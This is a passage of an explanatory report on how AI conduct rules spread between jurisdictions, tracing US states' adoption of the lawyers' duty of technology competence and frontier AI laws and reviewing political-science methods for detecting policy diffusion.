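# How AI conduct rules spread between jurisdictions: evidence from the lawyers' duty of technology competence and from policy diffusion research

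## What AI conduct rules are and what counts as their spread

An AI conduct rule governs how people or firms must behave when they use, deploy or develop artificial intelligence. Courts, regulators, professional bodies and legislatures write such rules. Each rule applies only within a jurisdiction, which is a state, a country or another body with power to make binding rules for those under it. When one jurisdiction adopts a rule, others often adopt it too, sometimes word for word and sometimes much altered. Political scientists study this process, which they call policy diffusion, and their findings give some basis for predicting which AI rules will spread.

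In February 2019 the Texas Supreme Court amended a comment explaining its rule on lawyers' competence. Under the amended comment, staying competent includes knowing "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology" (State Bar of Texas, *Texas Supreme Court addresses attorneys' tech competence in amended comment*, 2019). The new wording does not mention AI but covers it, because a lawyer who drafts with a chatbot is using relevant technology. The court took the language from the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation, which had approved it in 2012.

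The other example is a statute that Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It covers frontier developers, the companies that train AI models using computing power above a legal threshold (10^26 operations in the state laws that matter here). From January 2027, these companies must publish their safety practices and report serious safety incidents. Illinois was the third state to pass such a law and the first to require safety audits by independent outsiders, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The drafters worked from similar laws in California and New York. Pritzker said that Congress should pass similar legislation (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

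Both texts came largely from elsewhere, but they differ in most other respects, including who wrote them and the consequences of ignoring them.

### Who makes the rules, and how far they bind

| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | A professional body usually drafts it, and a state's high court usually adopts it | Guides the reading of a binding conduct rule; usually carries no penalty of its own |
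| Ethics opinion | A committee of a bar (the lawyers' professional body), often in reply to a lawyer's question | Advisory; leaves the conduct rules as they were |
| Court filing rule | A court or a single judge, for the papers lawyers file there | Binding on whoever files; the court can reject the paper or sanction the lawyer |
| Regulator's bulletin | An agency, such as a state insurance department | Tells firms how the agency reads existing law; any penalty comes from that law |
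| Statute | A legislature, in US states normally with the governor's signature | Binding on everyone it covers; the government can enforce it, typically through fines or lawsuits |

The Texas amendment is a comment, and comments are the hardest of these to classify. The ABA publishes a template for lawyers' conduct, the Model Rules, which binds nobody until a state adopts it. Each rule is followed by numbered comments. A lawyer who breaks a rule can lose the licence to practise. Comments, however, "do not add obligations to the Rules", according to the D.C. Bar's *Rules of Professional Conduct*, and the text of the rule controls where meaning is in doubt. Texas has nearly the same provision. Legal Ethics Texas' *Texas Disciplinary Rules of Professional Conduct* (1989) reproduces the wording, which calls the comments "permissive", and a lawyer who exercises the discretion they describe faces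 no discipline for it.

On that reading, neither the Texas court nor the ABA created a new duty. The ABA commission that proposed the 2012 wording took this view, writing in its report that the amendment "does not impose any new obligations on lawyers" and was meant as a reminder. The Massachusetts Bar Association quoted the report in *With new ABA ethics rule there's no more hiding from technology*.

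Many lawyers have understood it otherwise. John Browning, a retired judge who urged Alabama in 2022 to adopt the wording, called the ABA's vote a sea change and wrote that the duty would apply in a state only once that state's rulemaking body adopted it. Raymond argues in *No Comment*, a 2025 law review article, that a lawyer who misuses technology through ignorance already breaches the basic rule on competence, with or without the comment. She attributes the confusion to the comments becoming longer and sounding more like orders. Between 1983 and 2024, the comments to the Model Rules grew from 22,017 words to 48,544, and the number of times they used "must" rose from 27 to 126.

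Raymond's legal argument is stronger, at least in states that keep the ABA's statement of what comments are for (she notes that some have changed it). As she acknowledges, a comment can still add emphasis and encourage compliance. The D.C. Bar also notes that some judges have consulted the conduct rules when deciding what standard of care a lawyer owed in other kinds of case, so guidance on how to read those rules may matter outside disciplinary hearings.

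Ethics opinions have even less formal authority, but they can come sooner. In 2015, California's bar issued one that required lawyers in litigation to be competent in handling electronic evidence or to work with someone who was. The opinion quoted the ABA's comment in support, though California did not adopt that comment until 2021. Bar committees have since written opinions on generative AI in the same way, by applying the existing duties of competence and confidentiality to the new tool.

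Courts can adopt measures with more force than a comment, so a count of places that "have the duty" mixes texts of quite different weight. In 2016 the Florida Supreme Court's *In Re: Amendments to Rules Regulating The Florida Bar* changed both the comment on competence and the rule on compulsory continuing education. *NJ Justices OK Tech CLE And Reject Competence Proposal* (Keckley, 2025) reports that New Jersey's high court approved a technology training requirement in April 2025 but declined the comment. Puerto Rico went further than either and wrote a separate rule on technological competence, Rule 1.19, according to Legaltech Monitor's *Puerto Rico Adopts Duty of Technology Competence* (2025).

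### What diffusion is, and what only looks like it

Policy diffusion is the process in which one jurisdiction's choice raises or lowers the chance that another makes the same choice. For example, a rule that goes badly in one state may lower the chance that its neighbours try it. Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, a survey of the research, stresses the difference between this process and convergence, an outcome in which countries' policies grow more alike. Researchers often find that adoptions follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat as the number of adopters nears its ceiling. Diffusion can produce this curve, but so can other processes.

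Occasionally, one jurisdiction's influence on another is beyond doubt. Gilardi reports that Venezuela copied Mexico's legislation on tax havens so literally that the Venezuelan text referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature. Venezuela also blacklisted itself, because Mexico's blacklist had included it.

Most cases are less clear, because two other processes leave similar evidence. In one, jurisdictions respond independently to the same event. In 2023 a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the story was reported around the world. Judges who later wrote rules on AI in court papers may have followed one another, or each may have responded to the same news.

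Similar states may also make similar choices for their own reasons, which can be mistaken for diffusion. *Regulating AI* (2026) counted 31 US states that had set up committees to study AI, 18 of which had published reports, and cites research finding that states with committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. Two such states might pass matching laws simply because both were interested in the subject. But legislators also hear about other states' laws in these committees, so the correlation is consistent with diffusion too. Statistical methods can partly separate these explanations.

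Documents can help too, depending on what they are evidence of. California enacted its frontier law, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. New York was already considering its own bill, the RAISE Act, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* noted that autumn. The two texts differed markedly on definitions, obligations and penalties. New York enacted its bill in December on condition of an amendment, which was signed in March 2026. *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says the amendment brought the state "neatly into alignment with California". California's choice plainly changed what New York's law contains, but it is much less clear that it changed the chance of New York having a law at all. Forecasts need to separate those two effects, since a state can borrow the wording of a rule that it would have passed anyway.

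### Four mechanisms

Researchers usually sort the reasons one jurisdiction influences another into four groups. A household rule against phones at dinner can illustrate all four.

**Learning** means adopting a rule because of evidence that it worked for others, either technically (it solved the problem) or politically (its sponsors did not suffer for it). A family learns in this sense if it bans phones after hearing that the neighbours' children started talking at meals after a similar ban.

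**Emulation**, which some researchers call imitation, means adopting a rule because a respected author or peer has it, without evidence of its effects. The family bans phones because the head teacher does so at home, and doesn't ask whether the ban helped there.

**Competition** means adopting, softening or refusing a rule because of its expected effect on where business goes. The family drops the ban because the children have started eating at a friend's house, which has no ban.

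**Coercion** means adopting or refusing a rule under pressure from a more powerful government. In the household example, the grandparents, who pay the rent, insist on the ban or forbid it.

Gilardi doubts that coercion belongs on the list of diffusion mechanisms, but he includes it because much of the literature does. In his strict sense, diffusion occurs between units that watch one another, whereas a lender or a central government that imposes terms acts from above. There is also a practical reason to include coercion in forecasts of AI rules, since federal pressure is one of the main reasons a state might hold back. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that the US federal government "has actively opposed" state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

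Blatter, Portmann and Rausis (2021) criticize the typology more broadly in *Theorizing policy diffusion*. They argue that researchers assembled the four headings from whatever earlier studies happened to find, so the headings overlap. Learning can mean that an official revises an estimate as new data come in, or that a community of experts comes to share a belief, and the second is hard to tell from emulation. Competition leaves out cases where governments respond to each other's policies by agreeing on a joint standard. They describe emulation as a residual category for whatever perceptions and standards of appropriateness seem to explain.

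This confusion also affects measurement. Blatter and colleagues point out that studies have used the same indicators for different mechanisms, and Gilardi's survey supports this. Several researchers took the number of earlier adopters as a sign of emulation, but a study of pension privatisation took the share of earlier adopters in a region as a sign of learning. Geographical closeness is an even worse indicator, because it is compatible with all four mechanisms.

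Blatter and colleagues propose replacing the older headings with four motives, which they call interest, rights, ideology and recognition. They derive the four by combining two distinctions: whether actors pursue given interests or respond to shared ideas, and whether the relationship is between equals or unequals. Their scheme is tidier but has not displaced the older headings, which most existing studies use.

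Their criticism applies most strongly to studies that infer a motive from a statistic. It applies less where the decision-makers recorded their reasons, but even there the headings can overlap. In Texas, two bar groups passed resolutions supporting the change in April 2018, and the resolutions cited 31 states with similar language. The committee that then studied the matter noted that the words were in the ABA's comment and in many states' ethics codes. Neither fact is evidence of how the wording had worked anywhere, so this looks like emulation. But one of the resolutions also argued that legal practice was now "inextricably intertwined with technology", a reason Texas could have found without looking at any other state. A single adoption can have several causes, so the four headings are best treated as questions to ask about each case.

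### Why the lawyers' duty is a useful yardstick

AI statutes are too new and too few to show how far such rules eventually spread. The rule that Texas adopted, which lawyers call the duty of technology competence, has a much longer history. In August 2012 the ABA's House of Delegates added a phrase to Comment 8 of Model Rule 1.1, so that a lawyer "should keep abreast of" the benefits and risks of relevant technology. The ABA Journal's *Lawyers Have Duty to Stay Current on Technology's Risks and Benefits* reported that the proposal came from a commission the ABA had appointed in 2009 to study technology and globalisation.

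LawNext's *40 States, D.C. and P.R. Have Adopted the Duty of Technology Competence* lists the adoptions, nearly all with dates, from Delaware in January 2013 to Puerto Rico in June 2025. It also identifies the ten states that have not formally adopted the duty. Researchers studying a new rule can rarely see so plainly which jurisdictions have not adopted it.

Some states adopted the ABA's words verbatim, while others adopted a modified or less stringent version, according to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. New Hampshire's bar thought the original assumed more time and money than many lawyers have, and asked lawyers to keep "reasonably abreast" of the technology they and similar lawyers use. The District of Columbia only inserted the words "procedures, and technology" into an existing comment, according to *D.C. Adopts Duty of Technology Competence for Lawyers* (Ambrogi,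 2025). Adoption dates can also mislead. California is counted as adopting the duty in 2021, but its bar had relied on the same language in an ethics opinion six years earlier.

The main weakness of this comparison is that the technology competence rule placed little new burden on lawyers, and mostly courts adopted it. The ABA's commission thought lawyers already had to do what the rule required. Hardly anyone had reason to oppose it, and Florida's high court received no comments when it considered its amendments. A legislature considering a frontier AI law faces companies that object to the cost and a federal government that may object to the whole idea. Such a law would probably spread more slowly and stop sooner.

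The first few adoptions do not yet support that expectation. The duty of technology competence took a little over nine months to go from its first state, Delaware, to its third, Pennsylvania. Frontier AI laws took the same time to go from California to Illinois.

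## How the duty of technology competence spread, 2012 to 2026

### The ABA's vote in August 2012

After a long review, the ABA's Commission on Ethics 20/20 proposed the phrase that Delaware adopted in January 2013. Carolyn Lamm had set up the commission while she was ABA president. According to the ABA Journal's *Come the Evolution*, some observers hoped the commission would propose revolutionary changes to lawyers' conduct rules, and others feared it would. It mostly fine-tuned existing principles.

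*The Fate of Comment 8* (Rosenof, 2022), a law review article, traces how the comment was drafted. The commission's May 2011 draft did not mention technology. Its September draft added "the benefits and risks associated with technology" to the things lawyers should keep up with. By then lawyers were giving more of their advice electronically, and they kept clients' confidential information on laptops, phones and cloud servers as well as in filing cabinets. Some commenters objected that the draft might require more of lawyers than they could deliver, and that it gave no guidance on how much a lawyer had to know.

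Rosenof writes that the ABA adopted the September wording verbatim despite these comments, but in her quotations the final text has one extra word, "relevant", which limits the duty to technology that matters to the lawyer's work. This limit is loose, and several states later tightened it.

The ABA House of Delegates adopted the amendment on August 6, 2012, and *ABA Resolution Addresses Lawyers' and Technology* (Nelson, 2012) reported the result the next day. The amendment was part of Resolution 105A, one of six changes to the model ethics rules that the House adopted, according to the ABA Journal. It added the phrase "including the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology" to an older sentence, under which lawyers should keep up with changes in the law and its practice, continue studying and complete any compulsory training.

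The vote did not change any state's rules. To change them, a state's high court (or whichever body sets its conduct rules) has to amend the text, usually on a proposal from the state bar and after asking for public comment. In Virginia, the bar's council voted for the change in February 2015, the state supreme court approved it that December, and it took effect in March 2016. New York is an exception because the state bar association adopted the comment there.

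The process can also take much longer. The D.C. Bar proposed its amendment in April 2020, but the D.C. Court of Appeals did not ask for comments until October 2024, according to the D.C. Bar's *Court of Appeals Solicits Comment on Proposed Amendments to D.C. Rules* (2024). The court approved the change six months later.

### The count, year by year

Most of what is known about the spread comes from a list kept by Ambrogi (2018), a lawyer and legal journalist who began tracking adoptions in a 2015 blog post and moved the list to its own page on LawNext three years later. The table groups the states on that page by the year they approved the duty. It also includes Rhode Island, which is not in the list's total of 40 states. The Rhode Island Supreme Court approved the wording on June 17, 2026 (*In re Amendments to Article V, Rule 1.1*, 2026).

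The table also gives the adoption hazard, which is the share of jurisdictions still without a rule at the start of a period that adopt it during the period. For a single year:

adoption hazard = states that adopt during the year ÷ states without the duty on January 1

| Year | States without the duty on January 1 | Adoptions | Adoption hazard | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 50 | 4 | 8% | 4 |
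| 2014 | 46 | 7 | 15% | 11 |
| 2015 | 39 | 10 | 26% | 21 |
| 2016 | 29 | 6 | 21% | 27 |
| 2017 | 23 | 6 | 26% | 33 |
| 2018 | 17 | 2 | 12% | 35 |
| 2019 | 15 | 3 | 20% | 38 |
| 2020 | 12 | 0 | 0% | 38 |
| 2021 | 12 | 2 | 17% | 40 |
| 2022 to 2025, each year | 10 | 0 | 0% | 40 |
| 2026, to early December | 10 | 1 | 10% | 41 |

The list gives only an effective date for Arizona, January 1, 2015, so the table places Arizona in 2014 on the assumption that its court approved the change that year. The table excludes the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico because they are not states. Both approved the duty in 2025, and including them would raise that year's hazard from zero to two out of 12, or 17%.

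Yearly counts of adoptions are misleading for the middle years because they ignore how many states were left to adopt. Adoptions fell from a peak of ten in 2015 to six in both 2016 and 2017, but the remaining states were about as likely to adopt in 2017 (six of 23) as in 2015 (ten of 39). This share, the hazard, fell only after 2017. Its decline was uneven, partly because so few states remained; with 12 left, a single adoption moves the hazard by eight percentage points.

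Oklahoma became the 25th state to adopt the duty on September 19, 2016, a little over four years after the ABA's vote. The next 15 states adopted it over almost five years, and the 41st followed nearly five years after the 40th.

The pause in adoptions from 2022 to 2025 is hard to explain by chance. Between 2013 and 2021, states without the duty had 243 opportunities to adopt it, counting one per state per year, and did so 40 times. That is an average chance of about 16% per year. If each of the ten remaining states had kept that chance every year, independently of the others, the probability of no adoptions in four years would be about 0.835 to the power of 40, which is less than one in a thousand.

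So the ten states that still had not adopted the duty in 2022 differed from the earlier adopters, or the reasons for adopting had weakened, or both. Some difference is bound to arise because the most willing states adopt first, but we cannot tell from the hazard (the rate at which the remaining states adopt) how much of the pause it explains.

AI then seems to have restarted the spread of the duty. New Jersey's high court sought comment on the ABA's wording in November 2024, on the advice of its committee on AI. Puerto Rico's rule of June 2025 discusses AI at length, and Rhode Island's court issued its amendment together with guidelines on generative AI. The District of Columbia doesn't fit this pattern, because its bar proposed the change more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. The bar's report, which Ambrogi quotes, gave cloud computing, e-discovery and electronic filing as examples.

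The Federation of Law Societies of Canada also adopted a version of the duty in 2019, according to a post in Ambrogi's *Tech Competence Archives* (2024).

### How far to trust the dates

Ambrogi relied partly on readers to tell him about new adoptions, and he learned of some late. Montana's supreme court adopted the duty in September 2016 and Alaska's in March 2017. Ambrogi added both only in December 2018, after "an alert reader" pointed them out.

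Other delays were shorter. The running log on his original LawSites page shows that he added Utah and Colorado about nine months after their courts had acted. Because Colorado was missing at the time, he counted Oklahoma as the 24th state and Florida as the 25th. After later corrections, Oklahoma is 25th and Florida is 27th.

The log's errors were large enough to reverse the conclusion of anyone following adoption at the time. At the end of 2017 the log listed 28 states, but 33 had approved the duty. The log had grown by only two that year, from 26, which would have implied a hazard of 8% (two of the 24 remaining states), suggesting that few more states would adopt the rule. The corrected figure is 26%, the highest of any year. The most recent entries in any such list are the most likely to be incomplete, and nearly all entries in lists of AI rules are recent.

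Other people repeated the errors in Ambrogi's list. In April 2018, the Texas bar groups cited a figure of 31 states. Ambrogi's list had the same total in mid-March, when it still lacked Alaska and Montana, so it was probably their source, directly or indirectly. Hawaii's court ordered its amendment in August 2021, but Ambrogi did not report it until March 2022. Rosenof used the February 2022 version of the list for an article published that May, which included Hawaii among the states that had "refused" the wording.

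The choice between approval and effective dates matters less. Fourteen states approved the duty in one calendar year and put it into effect in the next. If the table used effective dates, the 25th state would be dated January 1, 2017, and Michigan would move into 2020, which otherwise has no adoptions. The rise and the later slowdown would both remain. Sources can also disagree about effective dates. LawNext reports that the District of Columbia's change took effect on approval, in April 2025, but the D.C. Bar gives May 6.

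### What states did to the wording

Most states copied the ABA's phrase. LexisNexis' *Litigation Technology Competence State Law Survey*, current to March 2023, classes 32 of the 40 adoptions as verbatim and seven as slightly modified. A strict count would exclude the remaining state, Louisiana, because it did not change its conduct rules and instead added a pledge to its lawyers' Code of Professionalism to "stay informed about changes in the law, communication, and technology".

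Whether a state adopted the ABA's wording verbatim is a matter of judgement. Rosenof and LexisNexis classify seven of the same states differently, partly because a state can keep the ABA's phrase but change the sentence around it. California did this in its comment, quoted in the Daily Journal, by writing that the duties in the competence rule "include the duty to keep abreast", which is firmer than the ABA's "should".

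The table lists the seven modified texts, along with West Virginia's and Rhode Island's.

| State | Approved | Departure from the ABA's text |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | 2014 | Covers "the technology relevant to the lawyer's practice" |
| West Virginia | 2014 | Lawyers "must" keep abreast, where the ABA has "should" |
| New York | 2015 | Covers technology the lawyer uses to serve clients or to handle confidential information |
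| Virginia | 2015 | Puts technology in a sentence of its own, separate from changes in the law |
| Colorado | 2016 | Referred to changes in "communications and other relevant technologies", without benefits or risks |
| Florida | 2016 | Asks for "an understanding of" the benefits and risks, as part of continuing study |
| Michigan | 2019 | Covers only what a lawyer reasonably needs for the client "in a particular matter" |
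| South Carolina | 2019 | Asks for "a reasonable understanding" of technology the lawyer uses |
| Rhode Island | 2026 | Covers "existing and developing technology" |

States that changed the substance of the ABA's language mostly narrowed the duty. Kathryn Hennessey, counsel for Michigan's bar, told 2Civility, the website of an Illinois court commission on professionalism, that Michigan's extra words made clear that a lawyer who can represent a client competently without a given technology need not follow developments in it. That answers the complaint people had made about the ABA's draft in 2011, that nobody could tell how much a lawyer had to know. New Hampshire addressed the same worry by keeping the ABA's sentence and adding an explanation that softens it. West Virginia, which used "must", is the clearest case of a state that made the duty stricter.

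Some states seem to have borrowed from each other as well as from the ABA. The New York and South Carolina texts share about twenty consecutive words, most of which are not in the ABA's comment. Both cover whatever technology a lawyer uses "to provide services to clients or to store or transmit" client information. Two committees are unlikely to have chosen the same wording independently. Rhode Island's phrase "existing and developing technology" also appears in Michigan's 2019 comment, but a four-word match is much weaker evidence of copying.

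A few jurisdictions put the duty somewhere other than Comment 8. Montana has not fully adopted the comments to the Model Rules, so it had no obvious place for Comment 8. Ambrogi reports that the state bar instead put the words in the preamble to the conduct rules. That let the rules mention the obligation without creating a separate one.

Puerto Rico wrote its separate, binding rule when it replaced its 1970 ethics code with one modelled on the ABA's. Under the text that Ambrogi reproduces, lawyers "must acquire the necessary skills" and maintain a reasonable knowledge of technology that may affect their practice. According to the comments to the rule, lawyers need not be experts in every technology, but they must check anything a tool has generated, especially before filing it with a court.

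Adopters have kept revising their texts too. In January 2026 Colorado replaced the wording it had used for almost ten years with the ABA's phrase. The Colorado Judicial Branch's *Rule Change 2026(02)* (2026) also added a comment listing other conduct rules that a lawyer's use of AI can affect, such as those on fees, confidentiality and honesty towards courts. In the same month Arizona became the first state to extend technology competence to judges, according to Esquire Solutions' *AI Drives Arizona's First-in-Nation Judicial Tech Competence Rule*. A count of adopting states does not include either change.

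### The states without it

At the start of 2026, ten states had no version of the duty in their conduct rules: Alabama, Georgia, Maine, Maryland, Mississippi, Nevada, New Jersey, Oregon, Rhode Island and South Dakota. Rhode Island adopted a version by order in June, leaving nine states without one.

New Jersey is the only one of the nine known to have formally considered the wording and rejected it. The proposal, in New Jersey Courts' *Attorney Responsibilities as to Cybersecurity & Emerging Technologies* (2024), closely followed the ABA's comment. The New Jersey State Bar Association opposed it. Its *NJSBA Comments on Technology and Cybersecurity Proposal* (2024) called the language "vague and unnecessary" and warned that it could expose lawyers acting in good faith to discipline. The association's other objection was specific to New Jersey. The state's competence rule had no comments, and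 the association argued that a lone comment about technology would make that aspect of competence look more important than the rest.

In April 2025 the court declined the comment and adopted only the training requirement, which the bar association had supported. Its notice, New Jersey Courts' *Attorney Responsibilities as to Cybersecurity & Emerging Technologies* (2025), gave no reason. Esquire Solutions' *District of Columbia Adopts Duty of Technology Competence* suggests that the court thought lawyers already had the duty. That is plausible because the bar association had argued this, but the court may equally have shared the worry about discipline.

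Georgia seems to have stalled on the change rather than rejected it. The state bar's governors approved it in November 2019 and planned to send it to the Georgia Supreme Court after a 30-day comment period. Four years later, Webb (2023) was still arguing in *The Lawyer's Duty of Tech Competence Post-COVID* that the state needed the rule. Legal AI Governance, an unsigned online tracker, listed Georgia as a non-adopter in spring 2026, with two committees studying AI rules.

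Maine took a smaller step in 2019, when it revised its rules on lawyers' training. Ambrogi called the result a "tepid nod" to technology competence. Neither LexisNexis nor Rosenof explains why Mississippi, Nevada, Oregon and South Dakota had not adopted the duty. Rosenof treats all the non-adopters as having refused. That overstates the case, because when she wrote, the District of Columbia's bar had already asked its court to add technology to the competence comments, and Hawaii had adopted the wording.

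Lawyers can have a duty of technology competence even where their state has not adopted the comment. The Maryland State Bar Association's *Navigating Ethical Concerns for Lawyers Using AI* says that the state has no specific technology requirement, but it interprets the general duty of competence as requiring lawyers to understand the AI tools they use. Alabama's bar issued a formal ethics opinion on AI in July 2026, according to Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing*.

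Some states that adopted the duty had also recognized it earlier in ethics opinions, as California did in 2015. In an opinion on cloud computing, New Hampshire's bar told lawyers to keep up with changing technology at least two years before the state's court approved the ABA's wording. Dating these two states by their opinions would place both earlier in the table.

Courts have also enforced the duty without the comment. In a 2008 Kansas case described by Rosenof, a lawyer tried to file a bankruptcy petition on paper after the court had made electronic filing compulsory. The Kansas Supreme Court suspended him for three months under the ordinary competence rule. The ABA voted on its comment in 2012, and Kansas adopted it in 2014.

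## How researchers separate diffusion from coincidence

A list of adoption dates doesn't show whether any state acted because of the others. The 41 states with the duty of technology competence may have responded to one another, or each may have considered the ABA's text independently. Political scientists have studied this kind of problem since the 1960s, mostly in American states. Their methods have improved a good deal, but none can settle the question from dates alone.

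### Ranking states by speed

Walker (1969), in *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States*, wanted to know whether some states are generally quicker than others to take up new policies. He collected adoption dates for 88 programmes, in fields ranging from welfare to highways, and scored each state on each programme:

score = (year of last adoption − year this state adopted) ÷ (year of last adoption − year of first adoption)

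For each programme, the first state to adopt scores one, while the last to adopt and those that never adopted score zero. A state's innovation score is its average over all the programmes.

The lawyers' duty shows how unstable these scores are while a rule is still spreading. Delaware adopted it first, in 2013, and before 2026 the most recent adoptions were in 2021. Texas, which adopted it in 2019, would have scored 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. Rhode Island's adoption in June 2026 raises the Texas score to 7 ÷ 13, or 0.54, though nothing in Texas has changed. Boehmke and Skinner (2012), in *State Policy Innovativeness Revisited*, point out this bias and propose a different measure: the number of policies a state adopted in a period, divided by the number of chances it had to adopt one. This is similar to the yearly hazard in the previous section, but it covers one state and many policies.

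Gray (1973), in *Innovation in the States*, more basically doubted that being quick to adopt laws was a lasting trait of a state. She ranked the states by how early they adopted each of 12 laws on education, welfare and civil rights, then compared every pair of rankings. Only 11 of the 66 comparisons gave a correlation of 0.5 or more, and 16 were negative. South Dakota, the slowest state overall, was among the first ten to adopt one of the laws. The exception was civil rights, where the same states tended to lead each time. So a state's general reputation as a leader is a poor guide to what it will do about AI, and its record on closely related laws may be a better one.

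### Why an S-curve proves little about copying

Gray also wrote down an equation for how a law spreads if states copy each other:

A(t+1) − A(t) = b × A(t) × (L − A(t))

A(t) is the share of states that have the law in year t, and L is the ceiling on that share. The coefficient b measures how readily contact between a state with the law and a state without it leads to a new adoption. Growth is slow at first because few states have a law to copy, and it slows again near the end because few states are left to adopt it.

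With invented values of b = 0.6 and L = 0.8 (a ceiling of 40 states out of 50), a law that five states have gains about two more in a year. At 20 states it gains about five, and at 35 it is back to two. If time runs continuously instead of in yearly steps, the same equation produces the logistic curve:

A(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−bL(t − m)))

where e is about 2.718 and m is the moment at which the law reaches half its ceiling.

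The equation accounted for at least 94% of the variation in the yearly totals for each of Gray's 12 laws. A close fit is to be expected, because last year's total always predicts most of this year's. A simpler equation without the copying term fitted almost as well. Adding the term made a statistically significant improvement for six of the laws, none of them on civil rights.

Gray's estimates of the ceiling varied in accuracy. For fair housing laws, her equation gave 39% of states, close to the actual 40%. For merit systems covering state welfare staff, it gave 149%, which is impossible. She made even the good estimates after most of the adoptions had happened, so they were not forecasts.

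Gray noted that the shape of the curve can't tell us whether adopters influenced anyone. If many small, unrelated causes determine when each state is ready for a law, the adoption dates will cluster around an average and thin out on either side, and the running total will again form an S. Adoption of the duty of technology competence roughly followed an S-curve, but it would also have done so if every state bar had begun studying the ABA's wording in August 2012 and some had taken longer than others.

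A sudden burst of adoptions can also look like copying when it has other causes. In 1913, 18 states passed laws giving aid to mothers with dependent children, only two years after the first such law. Gray traced the idea to a 1909 White House conference that every state could have heard about. Gray also found that in the most recent elections for governor, the reforming Progressive Party had averaged 15.2% of the vote in the states that acted in 1913 and 6.5% in those that acted later. A shared source and a shared political leaning could explain much of the burst, even if no state copied another.

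Federal law can produce the same effect. Only nine states had merit systems for welfare staff before Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935. Another 32 set them up afterwards, and the last seven followed once the federal board in charge made them compulsory.

### Event history analysis

Some early researchers explained a state's adoption of a policy by the state's own characteristics, and others by what its neighbours had done. In *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, Berry and Berry (1990) used event history analysis to test both explanations in one equation, and found support for both. Most later studies of diffusion have followed their approach.

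The data consist of one row for each state in each year. A state stays in the data until it adopts the rule and then drops out, because it can no longer adopt for the first time. The equation estimates p, the chance that a state still without the rule adopts it during the year:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a(t) + b × (the state's own traits) + c × (share of its peers that already have the rule)

The fraction p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds of adoption, and its logarithm is the log-odds. The term a(t) represents changes over time that affect all states equally. Peers can be neighbouring states, states with similar politics or any other group the researcher thinks a state might watch.

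In an invented example, a(t) is −3.0, support from the state's bar adds 0.8, and c is 2.5. The results below are for a state whose bar supports the rule.

| Share of peers with the rule | Log-odds | Chance of adopting this year |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0 + 0.8 + 0.0 = −2.2 | 10% |
| 20% | −3.0 + 0.8 + 0.5 = −1.7 | 15% |
| 60% | −3.0 + 0.8 + 1.5 = −0.7 | 33% |

If the true value of c were zero, the chance would stay at 10% no matter how many peers adopted. Researchers therefore usually treat a positive c as evidence of diffusion, but it is evidence only if the other two terms account for the rival explanations.

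The term a(t) accounts for shared shocks. The number of states with a rule almost never falls, so without it, c would also reflect anything else that grew over the same years, such as news coverage of lawyers citing invented cases. Many researchers give every year its own value of a(t). This removes the effect of any shock that affects all states equally, but not of one that affects some states more than their neighbours.

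Giving every year its own term creates a problem for studying the lawyers' duty, because c can then be estimated only from differences between states in the same year. If every court follows one national body, the ABA, there are no such differences. The yearly terms capture the ABA's influence, and c can come out near zero even though every court copied the same text.

Shared traits are harder to deal with. Neighbouring states often resemble each other in wealth, politics and industry. A group of tobacco-growing states might all refuse to ban smoking even if their legislators never spoke to one another. If the researcher omits tobacco from the equation, c will partly reflect this resemblance, which will look like influence.

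Results also depend on which states researchers count as peers. For decades they usually chose neighbours, partly because borders are easy to measure. Mallinson (2021), in *Who Are Your Neighbors?*, tested that choice on a large collection of state policies and found that the influence of bordering states had declined over time. States also followed others with similar ideologies, wherever they were. A forecast of AI rules should therefore give less weight to shared borders than an older study of lotteries would suggest. But states with similar ideologies also tend to want the same laws, so their influence on each other is even easier to confuse with a shared trait.

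### Pairs of states and inferred networks

An ordinary event history study treats all of a state's peers as a single group. Some researchers instead use pairs of states to find out which peers a state follows. Each row of data records whether state A moved closer to state B's policy in a given year, so researchers can test whether A is more likely to do so when B is rich, nearby or successful.

Boehmke (2009), in *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?*, warned that this design can make independent decisions look like copying. When Rhode Island adopted the duty in June, it became more like 40 other states at once. A study of pairs would treat that decision as 40 cases of one state moving towards another. The early adopters' characteristics would then seem to attract imitators. For example, if rich states had happened to adopt first, the results would suggest that states copy rich states,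 even if each had decided independently.

Part of the solution is to drop pairs in which A already matches B and so has nothing left to copy. Boehmke applied a corrected model to state pain management policies and reached different conclusions from those drawn with the standard model. Gilardi and Fueglister (2008) discuss the same problem, which they call emulation bias, in a guide to the method.

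Another approach infers links between states from the order in which they adopt policies. *Persistent Policy Pathways* (Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke, 2015) applied an algorithm to the adoption dates of 187 policies. If one state repeatedly adopts soon after another, across many unrelated policies, the algorithm infers a link from the earlier state to the later one. Dozens of such sequences are much less likely than a single one to arise by chance. Boehmke and other researchers later published the State Policy Innovation and Diffusion (SPID) database, which covers more than 700 policies and lets others map these links for particular subjects or periods.

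Inferred networks can contain false links. If two states have similar politics, but one has a full-time legislature and the other's meets every second year, the second state will tend to act later on policy after policy. The algorithm may then link the two even if neither ever looked at what the other was doing. The method also needs a long record, and three frontier AI laws are far too few to build a network from. The best a forecaster can do is use a network inferred from older policies and assume that it still applies.

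### Smoking restrictions in 675 cities

When a study finds influence between jurisdictions, researchers still have to work out which mechanism was responsible. The inconsistent measurement that Blatter and colleagues criticized makes this harder. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016) compared 114 articles on diffusion and found the same problem, especially in studies of emulation.

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, made one of the most careful attempts to tell the mechanisms apart. They tracked three policies from 1975 to 2000 in all 675 American cities that had at least 50,000 people in 2000: restrictions on smoking in government buildings, restrictions on smoking in restaurants, and limits on young people's access to tobacco. In an average year, a city without one of these policies had about a 1.5% chance of adopting it.

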